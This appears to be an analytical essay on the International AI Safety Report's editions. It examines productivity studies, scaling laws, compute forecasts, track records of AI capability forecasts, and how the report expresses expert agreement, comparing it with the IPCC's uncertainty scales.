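The 2025 edition states that studies show AI assistance makes developers more productive, and it gives the wide range of results for Copilot without explaining it. The First Key Update does better by comparing the 26% gain with the 19% slowdown and suggesting that the developers' experience, the complexity of the projects and the quality of the tools account for the difference.

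The 2026 Report again separates the speedups from the slowdown. Its account of what AI can do cites studies in which developers finished certain tasks 20–30% faster, while the slowdown appears a few pages later among the evidence gaps. The most useful comparison is in the labour markets section of the risks chapter. It cites a review of many studies, which found gains of 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. This is the closest any edition comes to measuring how much the benefit shrinks outside the laboratory, and it would have been more useful in the capabilities chapter.

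According to one heading in that chapter, AI is increasing productivity in medicine, education, software development and other sectors, which is more than the evidence under it supports. The medical evidence consists of simulated diagnoses, with a warning that the systems are not reliable enough for clinics. The education evidence covers how widely people use AI and the problems it causes for exams. Only the passages on software and on other office work, such as customer service and consulting, cite measured productivity gains.

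The International AI Safety Report concludes that the evidence on how much AI helps people is inconclusive. That is too cautious about the direction of the effect but about right for its size. Most workplace experiments found gains, including large randomised ones. The main exception, METR's first trial, had 16 participants in an unusual situation, and METR's follow-up leaned towards a gain. The first trial's lasting finding is that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so every survey on the subject should carry less weight.

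### Agents at work in late 2026

The evidence in the 2026 Report ends before agents became a normal part of work at AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on the work agents do for its research staff.

OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). The company also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

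Three days of output per human day does not mean that research moves four times as fast. Some of the extra work may be like the dashboard in METR's example, which a researcher builds only because it now takes little effort. People still have to choose tasks and check results. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's September data that would take four to eight hours needed human intervention.

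OpenAI's success charts also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the charts show a 57% success rate, although only 40% clearly succeeded. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more computing power by then, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to agents.

OpenAI could separate the two causes with a randomised trial, taking agents away from some of its researchers at random and comparing their progress with that of their colleagues. The trial would probably run into the problem that spoiled METR's second experiment, since researchers who often run several agents at once are unlikely to agree to work without them.

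## Extrapolations and forecasts

A trial with OpenAI's researchers could only measure existing AI, but governments also want to know what AI will be able to do in a few years, because laws and power stations take years to prepare. Each edition of the report therefore extends past trends in the resources used for AI and adds expert opinion on where those trends will lead.

### Scaling laws

The best-known of these trends are *scaling laws*, regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. For language models, performance here means predicting the next word of a text. Researchers measure the error as a *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A typical scaling law looks like this:

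loss = *L* + *a* × (training computation)^(−*b*)

*L* is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from experiments. Suppose *L* is 1.7, a model's loss is 2.2 and *b* is 0.15. Ten times as much computation would lower the loss to about 2.05, and a hundred times as much would lower it to 1.95. With the hundredfold increase, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word would rise from 11% to 14%.

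The 2025 Report states that scaling laws have held over million-fold to billion-fold increases in computation. It adds that researchers found these laws by observation, so there is no mathematical guarantee that they continue beyond the range tested.

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only a model's loss, which is averaged over all the words in a text. A government wants to know whether the next model will be able to find weaknesses in software, and the loss doesn't show that. Averages over many abilities are fairly predictable, and scores on broad benchmarks such as MMLU have risen consistently with scale. Single abilities are harder to predict because each one affects only a few of the words. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a difficult sum. If a model goes from giving the right answer a one-in-a-thousand chance to being certain of it, it has mastered the skill, but its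 loss falls by only 0.00007.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) blur the distinction between predicting a model's loss and predicting its performance on tasks. They write that ten times more computation tends to improve performance by a predictable amount on tasks such as code generation. A few sentences later they are more careful, noting that scaling laws predict technical metrics and that economic returns may not follow. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its gains were consistent with the scaling laws.

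### Emergent abilities

Adding large numbers is the usual example of an ability that the loss did not predict. Language models above a certain size could do it accurately when researchers prompted them to work step by step, while smaller models could not. Some researchers call such abilities *emergent*. Researchers disagree about emergence partly because they define it differently. Some mean only that an ability appears as models grow, without anyone designing it. Others also require it to appear suddenly or unpredictably.

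Some of the suddenness comes from the way researchers keep score. The Interim Report cites research in which certain abilities looked gradual once the researchers used a more continuous measure. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and the model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily as models grow:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
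|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Counting only whole answers would show almost nothing for a long time and then a new ability, which could have been predicted by counting correct digits.

This finding helps forecasters more than it reassures users, because the ability still arrives suddenly for anyone who needs the whole answer. A sum with nine correct digits is still wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Partial scores also give warning only of abilities that someone has already thought to measure. In 2025 Bengio reported some progress in predicting emergent abilities. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps in ability are.

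The 2026 Report also confuses the example by attributing the jump in models' ability to add numbers to step-by-step prompting alone, which can improve the performance of an existing model. Forecasters need to distinguish gains from better prompting from gains from larger models, because they can't predict from the size of new models that somebody will find a better prompt for an old one.

Increasing a model's scale can also make it worse at some tasks. When researchers asked for a common phrase with a new ending, larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending instead. Some of these declines may reverse in even larger models.

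### How large training runs will become

Forecasts of computation are the most exact predictions in the report, and readers can check them.

| Edition | Annual growth in training computation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | 4x | 40 to 100 times the largest published models by the end of 2026 |
| 2025 Report | 4x | About 100 times the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030 |
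| 2026 Report | 5x | 125 times, or about 3,000 times, today's largest models by 2030 |

The 2025 figures are consistent with each other. If training compute grows fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it passes 100 times GPT-4's level in the middle of 2026 and 10,000 times near the end of 2029.

It is hard to establish whether any training run has used 100 times as much compute as GPT-4. Developers no longer publish these numbers, and the usual estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, could be wrong by a factor of five. If that estimate is right, a run 100 times larger would need 2 × 10²⁷ operations. Bengio and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to report that the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by 2025. At fivefold annual growth, the forecast will come true on time only if the largest run of 2025 had already used about 4 × 10²⁶.

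Electricity supply is a rougher check on the prediction. According to the Interim Report, a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply could power a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre reaches about 1,200 megawatts and that Meta's planned Louisiana site should exceed 2,000. Developers were therefore planning sites with enough power for a run of the predicted size, but these plans don't show that anyone has carried one out.

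The 2026 Report is inconsistent about how much the largest training runs will grow by 2030. The section's summary box gives 125-fold growth, and the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures follow from fivefold annual growth, the first over three years and the second over five, and the report doesn't explain why the periods differ. The choice greatly affects the projected cost. The report puts today's largest runs at about $500 million each, and the 2025 Report has computing power per dollar improving 1.35-fold a year. On those figures, a run in five years' time would cost around $350 billion if it were 3,000 times larger than today's, and about $14 billion if it were 125 times larger. For comparison, Meta's announced spending on computing infrastructure was $65 billion in total.

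Both full editions describe growth at the current rate until about 2030 as technically feasible. They consider four physical limits: power, chips, data and the speed at which chips can exchange information. On chips, they argue that one company can capture a large share of the world's supply, which one study estimates at 10% to 40%.

The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips cannot keep growing for long. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year, so a share of 1% today would reach 32% in five years. Developers could delay the problem by training for longer, but eventually either chip production would have to grow faster or training runs would have to grow more slowly.

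Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given result. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this efficiency improves about threefold a year, but cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. They write that progress at the top of this range could let models match earlier ones with 10 to 100 times less computation by 2030. However, sixfold annual gains would reduce the computation nearly 1,300 times in four years. A reduction of 10 to 100 times over that period implies annual gains of about 1.8 to 3.2 times, in the lower half of their range. The mistake matters for any law that applies only to models above a fixed amount of training computation, because developers could build equally capable models below the threshold much sooner than the text suggests.

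### The dispute over whether scaling is enough

A forecast of how much computation developers will use leaves open how much AI capabilities will improve. The first two editions describe two camps on this question, which differ mainly in how they interpret past progress.

Optimists about scaling point out that GPT-1 could rarely write a coherent paragraph, and that larger models overcame this and many other weaknesses without any change in the basic approach. They expect more computation and refinements of existing methods to bring AI to a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks, because the scaling laws have held so far.

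The sceptics think the remaining weaknesses are of a different kind. In their view, deep learning (the approach behind all current general-purpose AI, which trains large networks of simple units) lacks common sense, an understanding of cause and effect, and a flexible model of the physical world. They also suspect that some past progress was memorisation. On this view, more scale would improve current systems but leave their basic limits in place. Further progress would depend on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and can take years to make work at scale.

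The two camps are partly arguing about different claims. The sceptics deny that scaling *alone* is enough, while the claim in the 2025 Report is that developers could succeed by scaling "as well as refining and combining existing techniques", which covers almost anything short of a new paradigm. For example, one camp can count training models to write long chains of thought as a refinement, while the other can count it as proof that larger training runs were not enough.

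Events since then favour the optimists on the broader claim, at least for mathematics and programming. Models built on deep learning have solved open mathematical problems and can complete software projects that take a person days. The sceptics were right that developers would need more than larger initial training runs, but developers found the additions in months rather than many years. The objection about the physical world still stands. The 2026 Report describes robots that have trouble with unusually shaped objects and unexpected events.

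The 2026 edition gives this debate much less space and concentrates on bottlenecks. That suits policymakers, who can find out whether power stations are being delayed but not whether a network understands causes.

### What "slow, rapid or extremely rapid" tells a policymaker

According to the Interim Report, different experts support the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid AI progress. The 2025 Report keeps this range. The 2026 Report states that progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically, and that experts disagree about which is most likely.

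This accurately describes expert opinion, but as a forecast it is nearly impossible to contradict, because any outcome falls somewhere in the range. It also leaves out the probabilities, which policymakers need to make decisions. Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent $20 billion of damage, but only if progress is extremely rapid. It is worth the money if the chance of such progress is above 5%. A minister who knows only that such progress is possible can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 40%.

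The range still has some use because it gives governments a reason to avoid plans that work in only one scenario, such as a training scheme that assumes AI will stay as it is for ten years. But this is a fairly weak conclusion, and most governments would have reached it without the report.

### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

The 2026 edition makes the range more concrete by including four scenarios from the OECD. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published on the same day as the report, contains the full analysis. The scenarios draw on experts' views and a trial version of the OECD's indicators of AI capability, according to the OECD web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which also summarises them.

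| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs detailed instructions and checking | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer, remember what is relevant and correct some of its errors | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
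| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many professional tasks that take a person a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Equal to or better than people at cognitive work, including setting and revising its own broad goals | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

These descriptions are much more useful than "slow" or "rapid" because readers can compare them with what AI does now. In the first scenario, progress stops after 2025, but it has continued, and AI agents can already finish software tasks that take a working week. Progress could still stall, but from a higher level, so a government that plans with these scenarios should raise the lowest one.

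The OECD and the UK's Government Office for Science don't give probabilities either. The latter's *AI Scenarios 2030* explains that its scenarios are tools for developing and stress-testing policy, not predictions. A department can use them to check whether its plans would survive each of the four cases, but without probabilities they won't help it choose between a plan that does well in the second case and one that does well in the fourth.

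### Forecasts with numbers

For probabilities, the 2026 Report relies on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which asks experts and others to forecast specific results by specific dates. Bengio and colleagues report these answers:

- Experts gave an even chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030.
- In the median forecast, AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.
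- In a pilot study, people were asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, taking 2018 to 2024 as the standard. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction.

The last estimate rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That must be the superforecasters' figure, since the experts' estimate was already 20%. Bengio and colleagues don't say how many people answered any of these questions, so readers can't judge how much weight to give the medians.

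One great advantage of FRI's questions over the range and the scenarios is that their answers can turn out to be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including his own forecasts, some of which he made on an FRI panel.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
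| LiveCodeBench Pro score (difficult programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI agents complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

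Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters on the two benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. The FRI forecasts in the 2026 Report were no more accurate. If they refer to the same set of FrontierMath problems, AI passed the score that experts forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

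The report's own extrapolation was also too slow. Bengio and colleagues started from the half-hour tasks that agents could complete in 2025, assumed that task length would double every seven months, and projected that agents would complete software projects of several hours by 2027 or 2028. On that trend, agents would have reached three-hour tasks in mid-2027, but they did so about two months after the report came out. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 may account for part of the difference, but the main reason is probably that recent growth was already faster than the seven-month rate.

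Todd made a similar mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster recent trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older one. He also misread low scores. Rises from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% are both doublings, though the first looks trivial, and an AI that keeps doubling its score will soon go from 4% to 32%. This reasoning works only while scores are low, because a score of 60% can't double.

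In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is awkward for a report that excluded private-sector input from its first edition to avoid conflicts of interest. But the ranking doesn't show that governments should trust company leaders, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good in a fast period. These 18 months amount to a single test, since the forecasts all depended on the same speed of progress. If progress had slowed in 2025, the superforecasters might have come first.

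Forecasters who were badly wrong about what AI could do were much better at predicting its short-run effect on the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

### Two views from November 2026

On 10 November 2026, two groups with links to the report published very different views of the next few years.

The first is the AI Futures Project, known for "AI 2027", a scenario of rapid progress. One of its members, Eli Lifland, informally reviewed the 2026 Report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts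 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Three months earlier, their own model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with their most optimistic member's settings.

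They then extended several trends, most of which reach a superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share much of their data. Some start from METR's estimate and others from Anthropic's figures or staff reports on how much AI helps. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which the same conversion turns into 1.2 to 2.4 times from AI alone. A speed-up at the low end would give much less reason to move the date.

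The forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its lead forecaster's expected date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly. The November change was much larger. Forecasters who use all their evidence should revise in both directions about equally often, so three revisions in the same direction suggest that this group had also been underestimating AI progress.

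The second group helped to write the report. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani were in the writing group for both full editions, and Arvind Narayanan was a Senior Adviser. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they disagree about what follows. They think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. In their example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in 2025 through the Knight First Amendment Institute, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

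They also doubt that AI is close to automating research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

Both groups could be right about the present. AI may be speeding up research 1.7-fold by writing code and running experiments, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. The disagreement is about how much of the human part will remain. In a simple model where AI does some of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed:

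speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work that people still do)

A 1.7-fold speed-up means that people still do about 59% of the work. Making six years of progress in two requires a threefold speed-up, which means that people do a third of the work. For a tenfold speed-up, their share must fall to 10%. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, but it shows how much open-ended tasks limit the speed-up. If AI did everything except the open-ended 30%, research would go only 3.3 times faster.

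Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers during 2027, the dates from Lifland and colleagues will look much more plausible.

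## How the report states agreement and disagreement

The International AI Safety Report uses a few stock phrases to describe agreement and disagreement, such as "most experts agree", "experts disagree", "it is debated" and "some researchers", and rarely states how many people each one refers to. A policymaker who comes across a dispute will want to know how many experts take each side and how good their reasons are. In November 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project and Kapoor's group looked at much the same evidence and expected very different things from the next few years.

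Expert judgement is evidence in its own right. Someone who works with AI agents every day sees failures that benchmarks miss, and some abilities, such as choosing a good research question, have no good benchmark. But agreement among experts is weaker evidence than a head count suggests, because they read the same papers and use the same products. If *n* experts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging their views is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

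*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.3, a hundred experts provide about as much information as three independent ones. Experts made a shared error of this kind about o3, when Bengio and many others thought the score it went on to achieve in abstract reasoning was out of reach.

### What stands behind each phrase

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. The procedures require the writers to state clearly where expert consensus exists, and to acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees. They don't define consensus or call for a survey of experts. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on wording, so "most experts agree" is ultimately his judgement of the field, made after comments from the panel and the other reviewers.

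| Phrase | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "Most experts agree" (all three main editions) | The lists of what AI can and cannot do | No survey |
| "General consensus" (Interim Report) | AI falls short of human-level reasoning | No citation |
| "It is debated" (Interim Report) | Whether new abilities appear gradually or suddenly | Papers on both sides |
| "Some researchers" (2025 Report) | AI cannot do genuine logical reasoning | One paper |
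| "Opinions on this among experts are mixed" (2025 Report) | The same claim | No citation |
| "Experts disagree" (2026 Report) | Whether organisations will soon catch up with what AI can do | One source for each side |
| "Experts disagree" (2026 Report) | Whether AI will greatly speed up AI research | A pilot survey |

The report cites the least support for its strongest statements of agreement. It usually cites papers for "it is debated" but gives no source for "most experts agree". "Experts disagree" can refer to a survey of forecasters or to just two publications with different conclusions.

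In 2024 and 2025 Bengio reported a "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. The summary of the 2026 Report drops that phrase and states as fact that current systems lack these abilities. This wording sounds more certain, although Bengio and colleagues also write that systems are improving in the relevant areas.

### What most experts agree AI can do

Each main edition has a short list of things that most experts agree AI can do, and another of things they agree it cannot do. These lists are probably the most widely read statements about capabilities in the series, because they appear in the "key information" box in the first two editions and in a table with icons in the third.

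| Subject | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Help programmers, write short programs | Help programmers, do small to medium-sized engineering tasks | Write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks |
| Conversation | Fluent over several turns | Fluent in many languages | Fluent in many languages |
| Maths and science | Textbook problems | Textbook problems up to graduate level | Well-posed, exam-style problems at graduate level |
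| Images and video | – | Images hard to tell from photographs | Highly realistic images and short video clips |
| Information and research | – | Find and summarise information from many sources | Contribute to research, for example with literature reviews |

The 2025 list also includes working with text, video and speech at the same time.

The software entry became more cautious between the last two editions, even though the length of task that AI agents could complete 80% of the time at least tripled that year. Someone comparing the two editions would think that AI had gone from handling medium-sized engineering tasks to handling narrow ones. The writers probably changed their standard of evidence because they had become more worried about the gap between tests and real use, but they don't mention the change in the list.

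All these entries still hold in December 2026. Developers rarely remove a general ability from their newest models, so a true statement that AI can do something tends to stay true but understate what newer models can do.

### How the "cannot" lists have aged

Statements about what AI cannot do have the opposite problem, since one success can end them.

| AI cannot | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | December 2026 |
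|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do useful robotic tasks such as housework | Listed | Listed | Listed | Probably still true |
| Avoid false statements | "Reliably" | "Consistently" | "With very high reliability" | Depends on the threshold |
| Have new ideas | "Entirely novel complex ideas" | – | Maths and science problems that need "novel insight" | False |
| Carry out long projects alone | – | Multi-day programming or research projects | Multi-day projects | False for some software, mostly true for open-ended research |
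| Do as well in languages with much less digital presence than English | – | – | Listed | Probably still true |

The Interim Report gave thin support for its item on new ideas. The body of the report says only that the ability of models to synthesise entirely new concepts "appears to be limited", and cites one paper, a review of open problems in making language models safe. Yet the box at the top of the section lists this ability as something most experts agree AI lacks. The 2025 Report dropped the item without giving a reason.

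The 2026 version of the item is better because a mathematical proof is either correct or not and specialists can judge whether its method is new, whereas nobody can say exactly what counts as an "entirely novel complex idea". But the same section of the 2026 Report describes AI systems that had already discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human ones. Bengio and colleagues could answer, as they note in the text, that these advances came less from the model's own power than from how researchers had built it into a larger system. That defence is weak because the table covers systems as well as models.

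The item became plainly false in October 2026. That month, Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a computer-checkable version. Theoretical computer scientists had worked on the conjecture since 2002. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to do so would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that have no known fast method.

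The best evidence that the AI did more than recombine known techniques is the judgement of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture. She said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, and few people were better placed to recognise an old idea in it. Her view of this proof is stronger evidence here than an uncounted majority's view of AI in general.

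The Interim Report's claim was probably right in May 2024. Its weakness was that it had no date after which readers should stop relying on it. The 2026 version also had no such date, and it stayed accurate for eight months at most.

The item on long projects covers two abilities that have progressed at different rates. The 2025 version put programming and research together, which was reasonable when AI could do neither. By late 2026, agents could do week-long software tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check. Progress in research has been slower, as the rejected papers from Kapoor's test and the frequent human help at OpenAI suggest. The 2026 Report shortened the item to "multi-day projects", dropping the distinction between programming and research shortly before readers needed it.

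No item on the lists gives a success rate, which matters most for the item on false statements. Suppose a model makes one false claim in every 200, and a typical answer contains 20 claims. Its claims are right 99.5% of the time, which many people would call very reliable, but about one answer in ten contains an error, which a hospital would not accept. Experts could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about the item.

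The remaining two items have held up better. The 2026 Report describes robots that can follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting, but they still fail when something unexpected happens. Breakthroughs in mathematics do little to change that. The language item compares performance in other languages with performance in English, so it could remain true for a long time. A model that answered 99% of questions correctly in English and 95% in Amharic would still count as failing, although it would be far more useful to Ethiopians than the models of 2025.

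### The annex of differing views

Under the procedures for the first two editions, the Chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus when the advisory panel can't agree. If they fail, the Chair decides, and panel members who still object can have their views recorded in footnotes or an appendix.

The Interim Report has such an appendix. It contains only two entries, both by Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, on the report's tone and its missing topics. He does not dispute any statement about what AI can do. The other nominees, from 29 countries, the EU and the UN, could have published objections to the "most experts agree" lists, but none did.

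The panel's silence only weakly supports the lists. A nominee with a small doubt about household robots has little reason to record a formal objection, and only the panel had the right to do so. The writers and senior advisers, who include well-known sceptics and people with very short timelines for advanced AI, had to settle their differences during drafting.

The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no annex for dissenting views. The option seems to have remained open, since a government notice about the panel that advises Bengio, last updated in July 2025, says the report can note them. Perhaps nobody asked, or perhaps the writers met every objection by changing the text. Readers can't tell which, but a line stating that no member asked to record a differing view would have made this clear.

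The general admission of disagreement also became milder. In 2024 and 2025 the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", while the 2026 introduction says that they "differ on some points". The narrower scope may explain part of the change. The team members still disagree as much as before about the pace of progress.

A vote would produce a clearer record. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve the UN panel's reports by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not, with dissenting opinions noted. With 40 members, a report could pass with 13 against, and publishing the count would show how contested it was. However, council members could amend the wording by the same majority to encourage political support, so the vote would partly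 measure what governments can accept rather than what experts believe.

### Too much disagreement or too little

Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* presented the Interim Report mainly as a record of disagreement about AI's current abilities and its future. The UK government treated the recording of disagreement as a strength, because showing where experts agree and disagree makes the report more transparent.

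The report's wording arguably exaggerates disagreement. "Some experts think X, while others think Y" is true whether 90% of experts hold X or only 10% do. The Interim Report's summary says that some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". One person could hold both views, for example by giving a slowdown an 80% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance, but the wording makes them sound opposed.

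The 2026 Report similarly states that experts disagree about whether automated research could dramatically speed up AI. It then cites pilot forecasts in which two groups gave median probabilities of 20% and 8% that six years' progress would happen in two. Individual answers may have varied a lot, but the text gives only the medians, which are both low and so show more agreement than the introductory sentence suggests.

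It is also fair to complain that "most experts agree" hides the minority, since the phrase could mean anything from 51% to 99% of experts. The Interim Report lists things most experts agree on, and shortly afterwards says that experts "often disagree" on whether AI has a given skill.

Bengio argued in 2024 that a scientific consensus was still forming, so the writers offered a snapshot of the field and often avoided confident views. Made-up percentages would have been worse than vague words. This defence is less convincing now. The 2026 team commissioned forecasts about 2030, yet its statements about the present, which are much easier to check, are still not based on a survey. The team could have sent the ten entries in its table to a random sample of published AI researchers. With 300 replies, each result would have had a margin of error of at most six percentage points.

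### The two scales of the climate panel

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the project. Like the IPCC's reports, the AI report has nominees from many countries and makes no policy recommendations. It did not adopt the IPCC's two separate scales for expressing uncertainty.

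The first scale is for *confidence*, and runs from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by considering the evidence (how much there is, how good it is and whether it is consistent) and the degree of scientific agreement. The second is for *likelihood*, and gives everyday words fixed probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
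| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC rates likelihood and confidence separately because the same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. If you have tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads, you can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. If a stranger hands you a bent coin, you might also say 50%, but with low confidence. The AI report has only the word "uncertain" for both cases. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, the two medians for faster AI progress would be "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

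### One statement rewritten

The 2026 entry on multi-day projects states that most experts agree AI cannot independently execute them. As this entry shows, adopting the IPCC's form would take a lot of work.

The writers would first have to define "project", "agent" and "success". Only software has enough data, so research projects would need a separate entry. "Multi-day" could mean a task that takes a skilled newcomer two working days (16 hours).

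They would then need a probability. Extending the curve through GPT-5's 50% and 80% time horizons gives about a 17% chance of success at 16 hours. The 2026 Report's technical supplement suggests a steeper fall, since it says that models with a 50% success rate at two and a half hours drop below 25% at four hours. Both put the chance of success at 16 hours under a third.

Last, they would have to rate the evidence. Several kinds of test agreed that agents get worse as tasks get longer, but METR had very few tasks of this length and had not timed people on all of them. The entry might then read:

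*In late 2025, the best AI agents working alone were unlikely (0–33%) to complete a given well-specified software task that would take a skilled newcomer two working days (medium confidence: limited evidence, high agreement).*

This wording is uglier than the original but much more useful, because readers learn that agents sometimes succeed. That matters to anyone worried about attackers who can try many times. The entry also has a date, and everyone can see when it becomes outdated. For example, if agents now complete week-long software tasks half the time, their chance on a two-day task is above 50%, so "unlikely" is wrong.

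### Whether a scale would suit a fast-moving field

The strongest practical argument for such a scale is that it would have exposed weak claims before publication. The Interim Report's item on novel ideas rested on one review, which the IPCC's method would class as limited evidence. With the scale, readers would have seen a low or medium confidence rating instead of "most experts agree".

The IPCC works under very different conditions, though. It publishes a full assessment every six to eight years and draws on long-running measurements of the same planet. Companies replace AI models every few months, and much of the evidence on a given ability may come from a single benchmark. By the time the writers had agreed on a rating, the system might no longer be on sale. Negotiating ratings also takes time, which the writers are already short of.

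Numbers can also make experts seem to know more than they do. The experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was wrong by more than three years, and a likelihood table based on their views would have spread the mistake in official language. But people could measure the mistake only because the forecast included a number and a date.

Readers can misunderstand even a well-chosen scale. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2009 that members of the public read the IPCC's "very likely" as a much lower probability than the intended 90% or more. Printing the range next to the word, as in the rewritten entry, helps. Readers may also take "low confidence" to mean that something probably won't happen, when it only means that the evidence is poor. That misreading would be dangerous in a report about risks.

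A full IPCC system would probably be too much work for a yearly report, and even more so for the Key Updates, which are meant to appear faster. But the "cannot" lists have never had more than five entries, and those entries are the statements most likely to turn out wrong. The writers could give each one a success rate, a date and a confidence level without rewriting the rest of the chapter.

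## The evidence dilemma: deciding before capability evidence is conclusive

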